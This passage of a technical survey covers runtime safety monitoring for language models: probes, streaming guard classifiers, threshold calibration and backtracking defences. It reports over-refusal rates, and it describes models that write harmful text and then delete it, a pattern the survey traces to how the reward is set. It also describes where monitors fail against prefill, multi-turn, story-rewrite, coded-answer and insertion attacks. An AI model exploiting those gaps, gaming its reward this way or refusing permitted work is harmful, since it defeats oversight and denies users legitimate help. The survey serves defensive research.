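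Even with a better rule, the ten-token probe missed 8.58% of short attacks, 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also raised false alarms on 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Probes are evidently still useful despite these error rates, since Google has used the findings to deploy them in Gemini. But the experiments covered only what users sent to the model, so they are evidence about pooling and changing inputs, not about catching harm partway through a response.

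### Representing harm and acting on it

Yang and colleagues found that during prefill attacks, a model can carry information about harm without acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds a similar separation in how models read requests. At the last token of a user's request, hidden states cluster by whether the request is harmful. By the last header token, they cluster by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that the model will accept looks like a harmless one.

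The researchers then gave the model a harmless request along with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's hidden states in the "harmfulness" direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the "refusal" direction, which normally makes a model decline, generally left the answer at "No". Some attacks seem to work by weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

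The header probe's results seem to conflict with this finding. On Ministral-8B, the lookahead version of *Any-Depth Alignment* still let through 60.0% of the AdvBench attacks on average, while the probe let through 2.0%. If header tokens mainly show whether the model is about to refuse, the probe should fail whenever the lookahead fails. Perhaps intended behaviour accounts for the most visible differences between header states, while a trained probe can detect a weaker signal of harm. The tests also cover different moments, since the grouping experiment took place before the response began.

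Even a direction that predicts harm well may have little effect on whether a response is harmful. In *ForeSight*, pushing the first token's hidden state away from the "risk" direction reduced the share of harmful responses from 79.3% to 70.0%. Pushing it in a random direction reduced the share to 74.4%, so about half of the reduction was not specific to the risk direction.

This distinction may not matter much to an operator, because the software can stop a response whether or not the model would have refused. It matters more to a developer who wants the model to make a lasting decision by itself. Ministral already seems to have enough information about harm, but it needs training that connects that information to what it writes.

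### Control of the serving software

Whoever runs the probe needs access to the hidden states and the ability to interrupt the response. The operator of a hosted model has both, but an outside customer of a commercial model usually has neither. As with [CLS], anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can remove the check.

The operator also has to decide what happens while the check is running. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library with two options. An inline probe runs before the next token and can stop the response at once, but the model has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, so more text can appear before the verdict arrives. For inline probes, the operator can set a time limit and choose whether the response continues or stops if the probe doesn't finish.

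If the software checks every 100 tokens but sends each token to the user immediately, the bookkeeper could still explain most of a fraud between two checks. Alfano and colleagues avoid this by holding back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once, this reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's hardware, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own graphics processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four that ran the model.

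## Running a guard model alongside, and setting its threshold

A guard model is a separate model that judges the text another model receives or writes. Most guards need only the text, so an operator can add one to a model whose hidden states are unavailable, and can replace the guard later without retraining anything else. But the operator has to run a second model and decide how suspicious a response must look before the software interrupts it.

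### Judging an unfinished response

A streaming guard reads the user's request, then each token of the response as the main model writes it. After every token it returns a score, usually the probability that the response so far is unsafe. The software raises an alarm when the scores meet some rule. Because the guard stores its calculations for earlier tokens, each new token takes only one more step.

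A guard designed for finished responses has to reread the response from the beginning at every check. If it checks a 640-token response every 32 tokens, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 640, for a total of 6,720. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a streaming guard's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response, while the running time of repeated checks grows much faster.

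The guard can't wait for the end of the response, because by then the user may have read it. But openings are often ambiguous. "Employees who falsify expenses usually start by" could begin advice to a shop owner on detecting fraud or instructions to a bookkeeper on committing it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a streaming guard can make two mistakes that an ordinary guard can't. It can stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or it can recognise harm only after the user has seen it.

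Training data adds to the difficulty because most datasets label whole responses. If every token is given its response's label, the opening about expenses is labeled unsafe in one example and safe in another, and the guard learns to give harmless words a score of about 0.5. Guard designs differ largely in how they deal with this.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its first design, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues), in January 2025. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it for two classifiers. One reads the request. The other reads only the response and predicts at every token whether the complete response will be harmful.

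The best-known results come from two versions. Human testers attacked one of them, a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

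The later version used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, not on this version with its low refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts. With only Claude's safety training, the ASR was about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the attacks that got past the safety training could therefore be detected before the model had written anything.

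A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described two weaknesses in this design that anyone with ordinary access could exploit. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded terms that made sense only when read with the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively.

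Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. It cost 50% more to run, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and later replaced that with a probe on the main model's hidden states. The production system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
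3. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

For example, if the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm from the probe usually causes some extra computation rather than an interrupted answer. The probe and classifier also make fairly different mistakes, which is why averaging their scores works better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers.

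| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found a method that got answers to all eight. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that did so for the system in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

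The large fall in cost is the clearest result. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and bounties also changed between some of the tests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. All these rates are for classifiers that look for one narrow group of topics. They would not flag the embezzlement question, and a guard covering ordinary crime would have many more borderline cases to misjudge.

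### What open guards try to predict

Outside developers can't run Anthropic's classifiers, but they can choose among several open designs or published methods:

| Guard | Parameters | When it checks | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Every token | Whether harm has begun |
| SentGuard | 4 billion | Every sentence or clause | Whether the text so far is unsafe |
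| StreamGuard | 0.3 to 8 billion | Every token | How harmful the likely continuations are |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Every token | Whether harm has begun |
| ADTGuard | About 16 million, added to the main model | Every token | How risky the text so far is |

To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team had to find the first unsafe token in each harmful response. They cut the response after each token and had several models continue it. A token counted as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model, given only the text up to that point, agreed. "Controversial" is a separate label for content that each operator can choose to treat as safe or unsafe.

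In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, human annotators marked a sentence in each of 813 unsafe responses, and the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. The guard's average accuracy was only about two points below that of the version that reads finished responses.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train StreamGuard to predict from a response's opening how harmful the full response will be. The training target for each opening is the average harmfulness of 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If 12 continuations of "First, create fake" are fully harmful and four are harmless, the target is 0.75, although the opening contains no instructions yet. A guard trained to find the first unsafe token should still give this opening a low score.

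On the same 813 responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% and missed 4.9% altogether. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size, were 89.9% and 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers to alarming questions from XSTest. StreamGuard's improvement is modest but useful, though the test contains little harm that develops later, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the responses.

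*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) waits for a natural break, then holds the new chunk of text in a buffer while the guard reads it and the main model writes the next one. The user sees a chunk only after the guard has passed it. Chunks averaged about ten tokens in the tests, so many were probably clauses, not full sentences.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged an average of 9.3% of safe responses. The two-sentence window starts at the beginning of the response rather than where the harm begins, so a guard that flagged the first sentence would be counted as successful even if the bookkeeper's instructions didn't begin until the fifth.

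*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a probe than to an ordinary guard, because it reads the main model's hidden states. A small network chooses which layers to read for each token. During training, the target for each token comes from the guard's own scores in the previous pass over the data. If the score for a harmful response goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 over four successive tokens, most of the increase comes at the third token, so the next pass treats that token as the most likely start of the harm.

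This avoids generating continuations, but the guard may confirm its own mistakes. Part of the training loss penalises any fall in the risk score from one token to the next. That could hurt the shop owner, since the score should fall once the words after "fake expense reports" show that the answer is about catching a thief.

### Judging the request instead of the response

Lenin and colleagues tested whether their first HaloGuard 2.0 model used the response at all when judging safety. They paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, so only the responses could distinguish the two cases. The model judged both correctly in just 13.9% of pairs.

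The training data explains this well, because 97.8% of its 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. A guard could do well in training by recognising a harmful request and flagging whatever followed, including a refusal.

They then trained a copy of the model on 106,043 new responses, one safe and one unsafe for each request. About half of the unsafe responses started with safe text, and the researchers wrote the two parts separately so that they knew exactly where the harm began. Averaging the weights of the two models raised the mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and reduced false alarms from 1,465 to 912.

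Two earlier attempts failed. In one, relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones halved false alarms, but the guard detected 17 percentage points fewer of the harmful responses. In the other, the safe and unsafe responses came from different models. Accuracy on pairs rose to 88%, but the benchmark score barely moved, probably because the guard had partly learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

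HaloGuard scores 83.6, compared with 81.9 for the largest StreamGuard and 81.0 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same benchmarks, even though it is a much smaller model. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, since Lenin and colleagues based some of the new training data on mistakes the guard had made on those benchmarks. It also still misses 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, one of the benchmarks.

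The paired test could be run on most streaming guards, and it would be sensible to require it before anyone relies on a guard for the novelist's scene, where the request is harmless.

### Speed and length

Whether a guard keeps up depends on how fast the main model writes. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than Llama-3-8B took to write a token. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, but it has as long as the main model takes to write a whole chunk. In simulations at up to 160 tokens per second, it added 36 milliseconds to an entire response, whereas pausing the main model for each check would have added 576 milliseconds.

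HaloGuard's reported time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is each response's share of the computation when the guard monitors 64 responses at once. The guard takes 23.7 milliseconds to check one token from all 64, and each response waits that full time, so the guard can follow each one at about 42 tokens per second. If the main model writes faster than that, the operator must hold text back or release it unchecked.

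A guard can also miss unsafe text in a long response. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, they score one window at the start and another at the end, which together cover roughly twice that length. In a much longer chapter, the bookkeeper's instructions could fall between the two windows. Wei and colleagues trained ADTGuard on requests and responses of up to 4,096 tokens combined.

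### How false alarms add up

Suppose a guard model wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of checks, and its errors are independent. Checking every 25 tokens would then interrupt about 7.7% of harmless 2,000-token responses (80 checks each), compared with about 86% if it checked every token (2,000 checks each).

Real errors tend to come in runs, since neighbouring checks overlap, and they cluster in responses about sensitive subjects.

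Over 1,000 harmless responses of 2,000 tokens each, a guard with an error rate of 0.1% raises 2,000 false alarms in two million checks. If these come in runs of 50, there are 40 runs, so the guard interrupts at most 4% of the responses. That is much better than 86%, but the interruptions mainly affect people with a good reason to discuss alarming subjects, like the shop owner.

Yu and colleagues measured this effect on their StreamSafe benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model for finished responses had an F1 score of 95.3 when it read each response once. When they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at some point. The streaming version flagged 12.6%. A guard's accuracy on finished responses is therefore a poor guide to how often it will interrupt safe ones.

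### Alarm rules and their cost

The simplest remedy is to require several alarms in a row, as Li and Kim do with their [CLS] verdicts. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two. This is useful against isolated mistakes, since with independent errors at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of two in a row at any given point is one in a million. But if a sustained misunderstanding produces errors in runs of 50, the rule removes almost none of them.

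Requiring a long run of high-scoring tokens also prevents a guard from detecting short harmful answers. Benchmarks tend not to reveal this weakness because most of their unsafe responses are long. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. Consecutive scores of 0.75 and 0.72 would trigger it, while 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90 would not.

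Another approach is to smooth the scores. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this with a 16-token window in training and a running average in use. Suppose harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones score 4. One harmless token mistakenly scored 4 raises a 16-token average only from −4 to −3.5. But when the response turns harmful, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero.

Smoothing works best when the training loss also weights each position by *e* raised to its average score. A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The loss therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating a harmless opening as safe, even if the response later turns harmful, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

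*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier to check the flags raised by the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. When the guard flags a token, the verifier predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The software stops the response only if both judge it unsafe. With GPT-4o as the main model, this reduced over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. However, the main model keeps writing while the verifier reasons, which can take up to 1,024 tokens.

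The cost of each rule in harmful text is easiest to compare under ideal conditions. The table assumes that the guard recognises every harmful token at once and that the verifier writes 100 tokens at the same speed as the main model:

| Alarm rule | Harmful tokens written before the software can stop |
|---|---|
| One unsafe token | 1 |
| Two unsafe tokens in a row | 2 |
| 16-token average reaches zero | 8 |
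| One check per ten-token chunk | 1 to 10 |
| One unsafe token, then a verifier | About 101 |

If the software displays each token immediately, the user sees all of this text. If the software holds the text back, as SentGuard does, the user has to wait instead. A delay of eight tokens is barely noticeable, but 100 tokens take several seconds at ordinary speeds. Faults in the surrounding software can matter more than the rule. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, an error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

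### Calibrating on whole responses

Whatever the rule, the operator can choose the threshold without assuming anything about how errors are related:

1. Collect harmless responses that resemble real traffic in length and subject.
2. Replay each one through the guard and record the highest score the alarm rule reaches at any point.
3. Set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of the responses exceed it.

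With 10,000 responses and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. With only 1,000, a single odd response would determine it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets most of its thresholds this way, allowing refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The operator can then replay harmful responses where the start of the harm is known and count the tokens from there to the alarm.

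A threshold chosen on short chats will interrupt long answers more often, since each extra token is another chance for a high score. An average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate on certain subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Setting a separate threshold for each subject would require the guard to recognise the subject first. Lenin and colleagues use one rule throughout for this reason, and report that tuning it for each benchmark would have inflated their average score by about three points.

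StreamGuard gives a rough idea of how many more real alarms come late when a guard model raises fewer false ones. Kavumba and colleagues trained versions to predict the highest, average or lowest harm score among the continuations. The false alarm rates on XSTest answers were 6.8%, 4.5% and 4.1% respectively, and the shares of on-time alarms were 95.1%, 92.6% and 82.5%. Switching from the average to the lowest score removed very few false alarms and made many more real ones late or absent.

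### Refusals that contain harm

Guards have particular trouble with responses that refuse and comply at once, such as "I can't help with that, but here is how people usually do it" followed by instructions. The insertion attacks in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also produce harmful advice inside a refusal. A guard should flag both kinds of response despite the refusal.

Ordinary training data teaches a guard to treat an opening refusal as strong evidence that the whole response is safe. HaloGuard's first dataset contained 94,455 responses that simply refused, all of them safe. At most 3,122 of its unsafe responses began with any safe text, whether a refusal or something else. A guard that treated an opening refusal as proof of safety would therefore be right about 97% of the time. Lenin and colleagues found that responses that refuse and then comply were among their first model's characteristic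 failures, and they wrote new training examples to correct this.

This could undermine a guard when a lasting decision is most needed. If a model begins by refusing and then produces harmful content, the guard still reads the refusal, and its wording may make the harmful part look safe. Smoothing makes this slightly worse. If the tokens of a refusal score −8 instead of −4, a 16-token average takes 11 harmful tokens instead of eight to reach zero.

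After writing harmful advice, a model may apologise, as many methods for training recovery encourage it to do. The apology shouldn't cancel the alarm, because the advice is still in the response. HaloGuard 2.0 prevents this by making its verdict permanent once the rule has fired.

An operator can check for the problem by taking harmful responses that the guard already detects, adding a refusal before, inside or after the harmful part, and counting how many the guard then judges safe. The share should be close to zero for each position.

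## Acting on a changed verdict

Once a check reports that a response has turned unsafe, the system has to do something about it. The main options differ in what the reader sees, what stays in the context (the text the model reads before writing each new token) and what happens if the alarm was false:

| Action | What the reader gets | What stays in the context | Effect on a harmless response |
|---|---|---|---|
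| Stop | The response so far, cut short | The response so far | The reader gets part of an answer |
| Insert a refusal | The response so far, then an apology | The response so far and the apology | The reader gets part of an answer and an unwarranted apology |
| Shift next-token probabilities | One response that changes course | The whole response | The answer may become vaguer or turn into a refusal |
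| Start again | A new response | Often both responses | The reader waits longer and may lose a good answer |
| Remove the bad span | The response without that span | Often the removed span too | The reader loses a few words |

### Stopping the response

Anthropic's commercial service stops a response when a classifier detects a violation. The company's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, explains that the stream of text then ends with a marker giving "refusal" as the reason. Any text sent before the marker has already reached the developer's software. Until the developer deletes or rephrases the turn that caused the refusal, or clears the conversation, the service will keep refusing.

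Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends sending the refused request to another Claude model, which can usually answer it. The advice covers Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and several others. This would help the shop owner whose answer stopped halfway, but the outcome would then also depend on the second model's safeguards.

The [CLS] method inserts a refusal, so the reader at least knows why the answer ended. Neither action removes harmful text that the reader has already seen.

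### Shifting the first tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, change the probabilities from which the software picks each token. They noticed that even when an attack makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words such as "Sorry" remain among the top candidates. To promote those words, they compare the original model with an "expert", a copy they finetuned on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. Each candidate token x gets a new value:

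P(x) = p(x) + α · (p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α controls the strength of the shift. Xu and colleagues set α to 3. The candidates are the tokens that appear in both models' lists of top tokens, which the software lengthens until they have at least five in common.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.70. The new value for "Sure" is 0.80 + 3 × (−0.70) = −1.30, and for "Sorry" it is 0.05 + 3 × 0.65 = 2.00. These aren't valid probabilities, but software that picks the highest value will choose "Sorry". On a harmless request the two models should mostly agree, so the shift should be small.

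On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, the ASR fell from 100% to 4% for GCG and from 100% to zero for DeepInception. Writing each token took 7% longer on average, because the software applied the rule only to the first two. Xu and colleagues reasoned that attacks usually succeed by getting a compliant opening, and that using the rule throughout would slow the model down and make its answers too cautious.

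From the third token onwards, the original model writes alone. If the novelist's bookkeeper starts giving usable instructions at token 240, the rule is no longer operating. A refusal at the start doesn't solve this either. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first rejected a harmful request and then agreed to it. That is about one in eight, though they call such cases rare. Their attack success rate counts any response containing a stock refusal phrase as a failed attack, so it could miss these responses.

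### Correcting later tokens

Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, check the model's most likely next tokens at every step. Their software estimates the hidden state that each token would produce, scores these states with a linear classifier, and picks a token by its score instead of its original probability.

The classifier learned from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, without any responses. When a request is harmful, tokens in a refusal tend to get higher "harmful" scores than tokens in a compliant answer. The paper's formula therefore picks the candidate with the highest score, although the text describes this as choosing the least harmful one. The classifier may be detecting the model's recognition of a harmful request, which wouldn't help in the novelist's case because that request is harmless.

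On Vicuna-13B, the method reduced compliance with harmful requests from 28.0% to 1.3%, compared with 2.0% for SafeDecoding. It refused 12% of harmless XSTest questions, while SafeDecoding refused 72%. However, Zeng and colleagues counted refusals on harmless questions by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed corrections made partway through a sentence. In their example, a reply to a question about car theft begins "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable", which is safe but may confuse a reader.

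Vicuna-13B generated 78 tokens a second with this method and 32 without it, even though the method checks several candidates. The gain comes from a small module that predicts hidden states without running the whole model. Without the module, the speed fell to 17 tokens a second. The method can't produce a safe response if none of the model's top candidates leads to one.

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds two parts to models that handle images as well as text. A recogniser reads the hidden state at each step and estimates whether the response is about to become unsafe. If it detects danger, the system switches on a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model writes.

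Ma and colleagues trained the adapter on responses cut off just before the first risky token. It learned to continue with a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and then safe text. A recogniser score above 0.8 triggers an alarm, which switches the adapter on for the next eight tokens. Each further alarm restarts that period. For example, an alarm at step 100 keeps the adapter on for tokens 101 to 108, and a second alarm at step 105 keeps it on until token 113. The adapter can't change token 100, because the model has already calculated that token's probabilities by the time the score is available.

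With Qwen3.5-9B, leaving the adapter on permanently raised the average safety score from 86.6 to 89.4 but lowered the average on general tasks from 67.9 to 60.4. Switching it on only when needed gave averages of 88.9 and 67.6. Ma and colleagues also tested the recogniser on pairs of safe and unsafe openings to the same request. It detected 92.0% of the unsafe ones, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct, so its decisions depended on more than the request.

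The safety gain is less certain. Extending the intervention from eight tokens to twelve returned the safety score to 86.5, the same as with no adapter. Four more tokens seem unlikely to remove the whole benefit, so differences of about two points may be partly noise.

A false alarm may also affect more than eight tokens. If the adapter writes "I should stop here" in the shop owner's answer, the original model could easily keep refusing after the adapter switches off.

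### Starting again

The methods described so far can't retract text the model has already written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a [RESET] token for this purpose. When the model writes the token, the software discards everything the model wrote before it and returns only what follows.

The training has two stages. In supervised finetuning, the model sees the beginning of an unsafe response, cut at a point where a guard model already judges it unsafe, and learns to write [RESET] and a safe response. The loss doesn't cover the unsafe beginning. The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of pair:

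- A response that begins unsafely, resets and becomes safe is better than one that stays unsafe.
- A response that is safe throughout is better than one that begins safely, resets and becomes unsafe.

The second stage, DPO, matters most. After supervised finetuning alone, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its responses to harmful requests. After DPO it reset in 49.9%, and 1.5% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without the [RESET] token. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. AutoDAN still succeeded 37.0% of the time, down from 84.0%.

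Many of those resets were probably unnecessary, because only about one response in twenty was unsafe without them. This may be because no pair in the training data penalises a needless reset that leads to another safe response. Zhang and colleagues mention such pairs but left them out for simplicity. On ordinary tasks, their models almost never reset.

On the harmful requests, readers waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. An operator can reduce both slowdowns by subtracting a fixed amount from the logit of [RESET]. Subtracting 5 recovered most of the lost speed and kept safety at a similar level, but subtracting 20 roughly doubled the share of unsafe responses.

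A full reset is reasonable for the embezzlement question, where nothing in a harmful answer is worth keeping, but it works poorly for the novelist, who would lose three good paragraphs because of a problem in the fourth.

### Removing only the bad span

In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct part of a response. After writing harmful text, the model writes a [BACKTRACK] token, repeats the harmful span to mark what the software should delete, then writes a [REPLACE] token and a safe substitute. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a medical researcher could turn off corrections about medical information without affecting those for racism.

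On 100 test responses with harmful text partway through, the ASR for Gemma-2-9B was 9% with this method, 45% with a "reset" method and 52% with ordinary instruction tuning. The gap between the first two is hard to interpret because the 45% may not measure Zhang and colleagues' design. The paper attributes its reset method to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples contain no [RESET] token.

Repeating the harmful span is wasteful, so *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repetition with two tokens. The first gives the category of the violation, and the second, [BACKTRACK_BY_X], gives the number of tokens to delete. The model then continues from the last safe point.

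Suppose the novelist's scene runs safely for 240 tokens, then the bookkeeper gives 12 tokens of usable instructions. The model writes the category token, [BACKTRACK_BY_12] and another 100 tokens of safe story. It has written 240 + 12 + 2 + 100 = 354 tokens, and the reader sees 340 of them. With the older repeat-and-replace format, the same correction would take 366 tokens. A full reset and complete rewrite would take 252 + 1 + 340 = 593 tokens.

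The model has to count the tokens correctly. If it wrote [BACKTRACK_BY_10], the first two harmful tokens would stay in the scene, joined awkwardly to the new text. If it wrote [BACKTRACK_BY_15], it would also remove about three harmless words of the story.

### Training the correction

To make training examples, Sel and colleagues take a safe answer from the model they are going to train and insert a harmful passage where it fits the context. Because they know the passage's exact length and how the safe answer continues, they can supply the correct value of X and the correct next words. (The paper's formula leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, since the model would then have nothing to delete.) Their earlier data had made answers worse, and the backtracking model won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The new data raised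 its win rate to 49.4%.

After supervised training on 300,000 such examples, the model practises on its own responses. A separate language model, the critic, looks for violations and assigns a reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote harmful text and did not backtrack | −1 |
| Deleted text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued well | +1 |
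| Deleted harmful text, but the result was unsafe, incoherent or unhelpful | −0.2 |

With these numbers, backtracking is better when q, the probability that the text contains a violation, is above a threshold. If the model can always repair a violation, backtracking earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average and carrying on earns (1 − q) − q, so the threshold is 3/7, or about 43%. If repairs always fail, the threshold rises to about 65%.

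The rewards also have two questionable features. A response that is still unsafe after a justified deletion loses only 0.2, but would lose 1 without the deletion. A model that writes something harmful and then removes it gets the same reward as a model that never wrote it.

### Results of backtracking

Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their middle-filling attack places harmful material after a harmless beginning, much like the insertion attacks in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the range of ASRs across the five models, including versions with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's hidden states on harmful text:

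| Training | Middle-filling attack | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| Backtracking, supervised training only | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training alone does as well as the full method against middle-filling. This makes sense because its examples also have harmful passages in the middle of safe answers. A developer mainly concerned about inserted text could skip the reinforcement learning, which took 550 of the roughly 800 GPU hours needed to train each model.

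Reinforcement learning makes a large difference on plain harmful requests, where the model has to notice harm it wrote itself. Sel and colleagues suggest that it also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text, but their ablation only weakly supports this. When they prevented a fully trained model from using its backtracking tokens, its ASR rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% for instruction tuning. The model apparently still wrote harmful text quite often and then deleted it, which isn't surprising, since it earns +1 whether it avoids harmful text or deletes it.

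Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths barely changed, but those tests don't measure how often the model would delete "fake expense reports" from the shop owner's answer.

### Deleted text in the context

In both Zhang and colleagues' method and the newer backtracking method, deletion changes only what the reader sees. The harmful span stays in the context, and the model still attends to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can help the model write something safer, since the context shows what to avoid. But autoregressive consistency, the model's tendency to continue in line with earlier text, makes further harmful text more likely.

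The alternative is to return the model to its state before the span began. The software would have to delete the span's entries in the KV cache as well as the visible words, because leftover entries can affect later decisions. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), cache entries left over from a cancelled step changed a language agent's decision in 25 of 63 test conditions, even though the visible text was identical. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a similar deletion for a guard model that checks one claim at a time, erasing the rejected claim from the guard's cache and keeping the verified ones.

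After a clean deletion, the context is the same as before, so the model's probabilities are too. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will write the same harmful span again. The system therefore has to change something, perhaps by switching on a safety adapter or ruling out the first token of the deleted span. A direct comparison of these options with leaving the text in place would be valuable, especially for long spans.

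### Text the reader has already seen

Software can't reliably take back text it has already sent. A chat window can erase words from the screen, but the reader may have already read them, and an attacker can record the whole stream.

Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer that holds back the latest tokens until the model has had time to delete them. In the novelist's scene, the buffer must hold at least the 12 harmful tokens when the category token arrives. At 50 tokens a second, a 12-token buffer delays the text by about a quarter of a second. If the model produced the category token only after 60 harmful tokens, that buffer would already have released 48 of them.

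The buffer therefore limits how much text the model can retract before the reader sees it, whatever value of X the model writes. With a full reset, only holding back the entire response guarantees that the reader never sees the discarded version. The ablation result makes buffering more important, because if a model often drafts harmful text and then removes it, an operator who streams without a buffer loses much of the protection.

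### Grading the content of the answer

Most of these methods assume that a response should either continue or become a refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue for judging what the answer contains. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting firework material from a distance. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although both asked for the same information.

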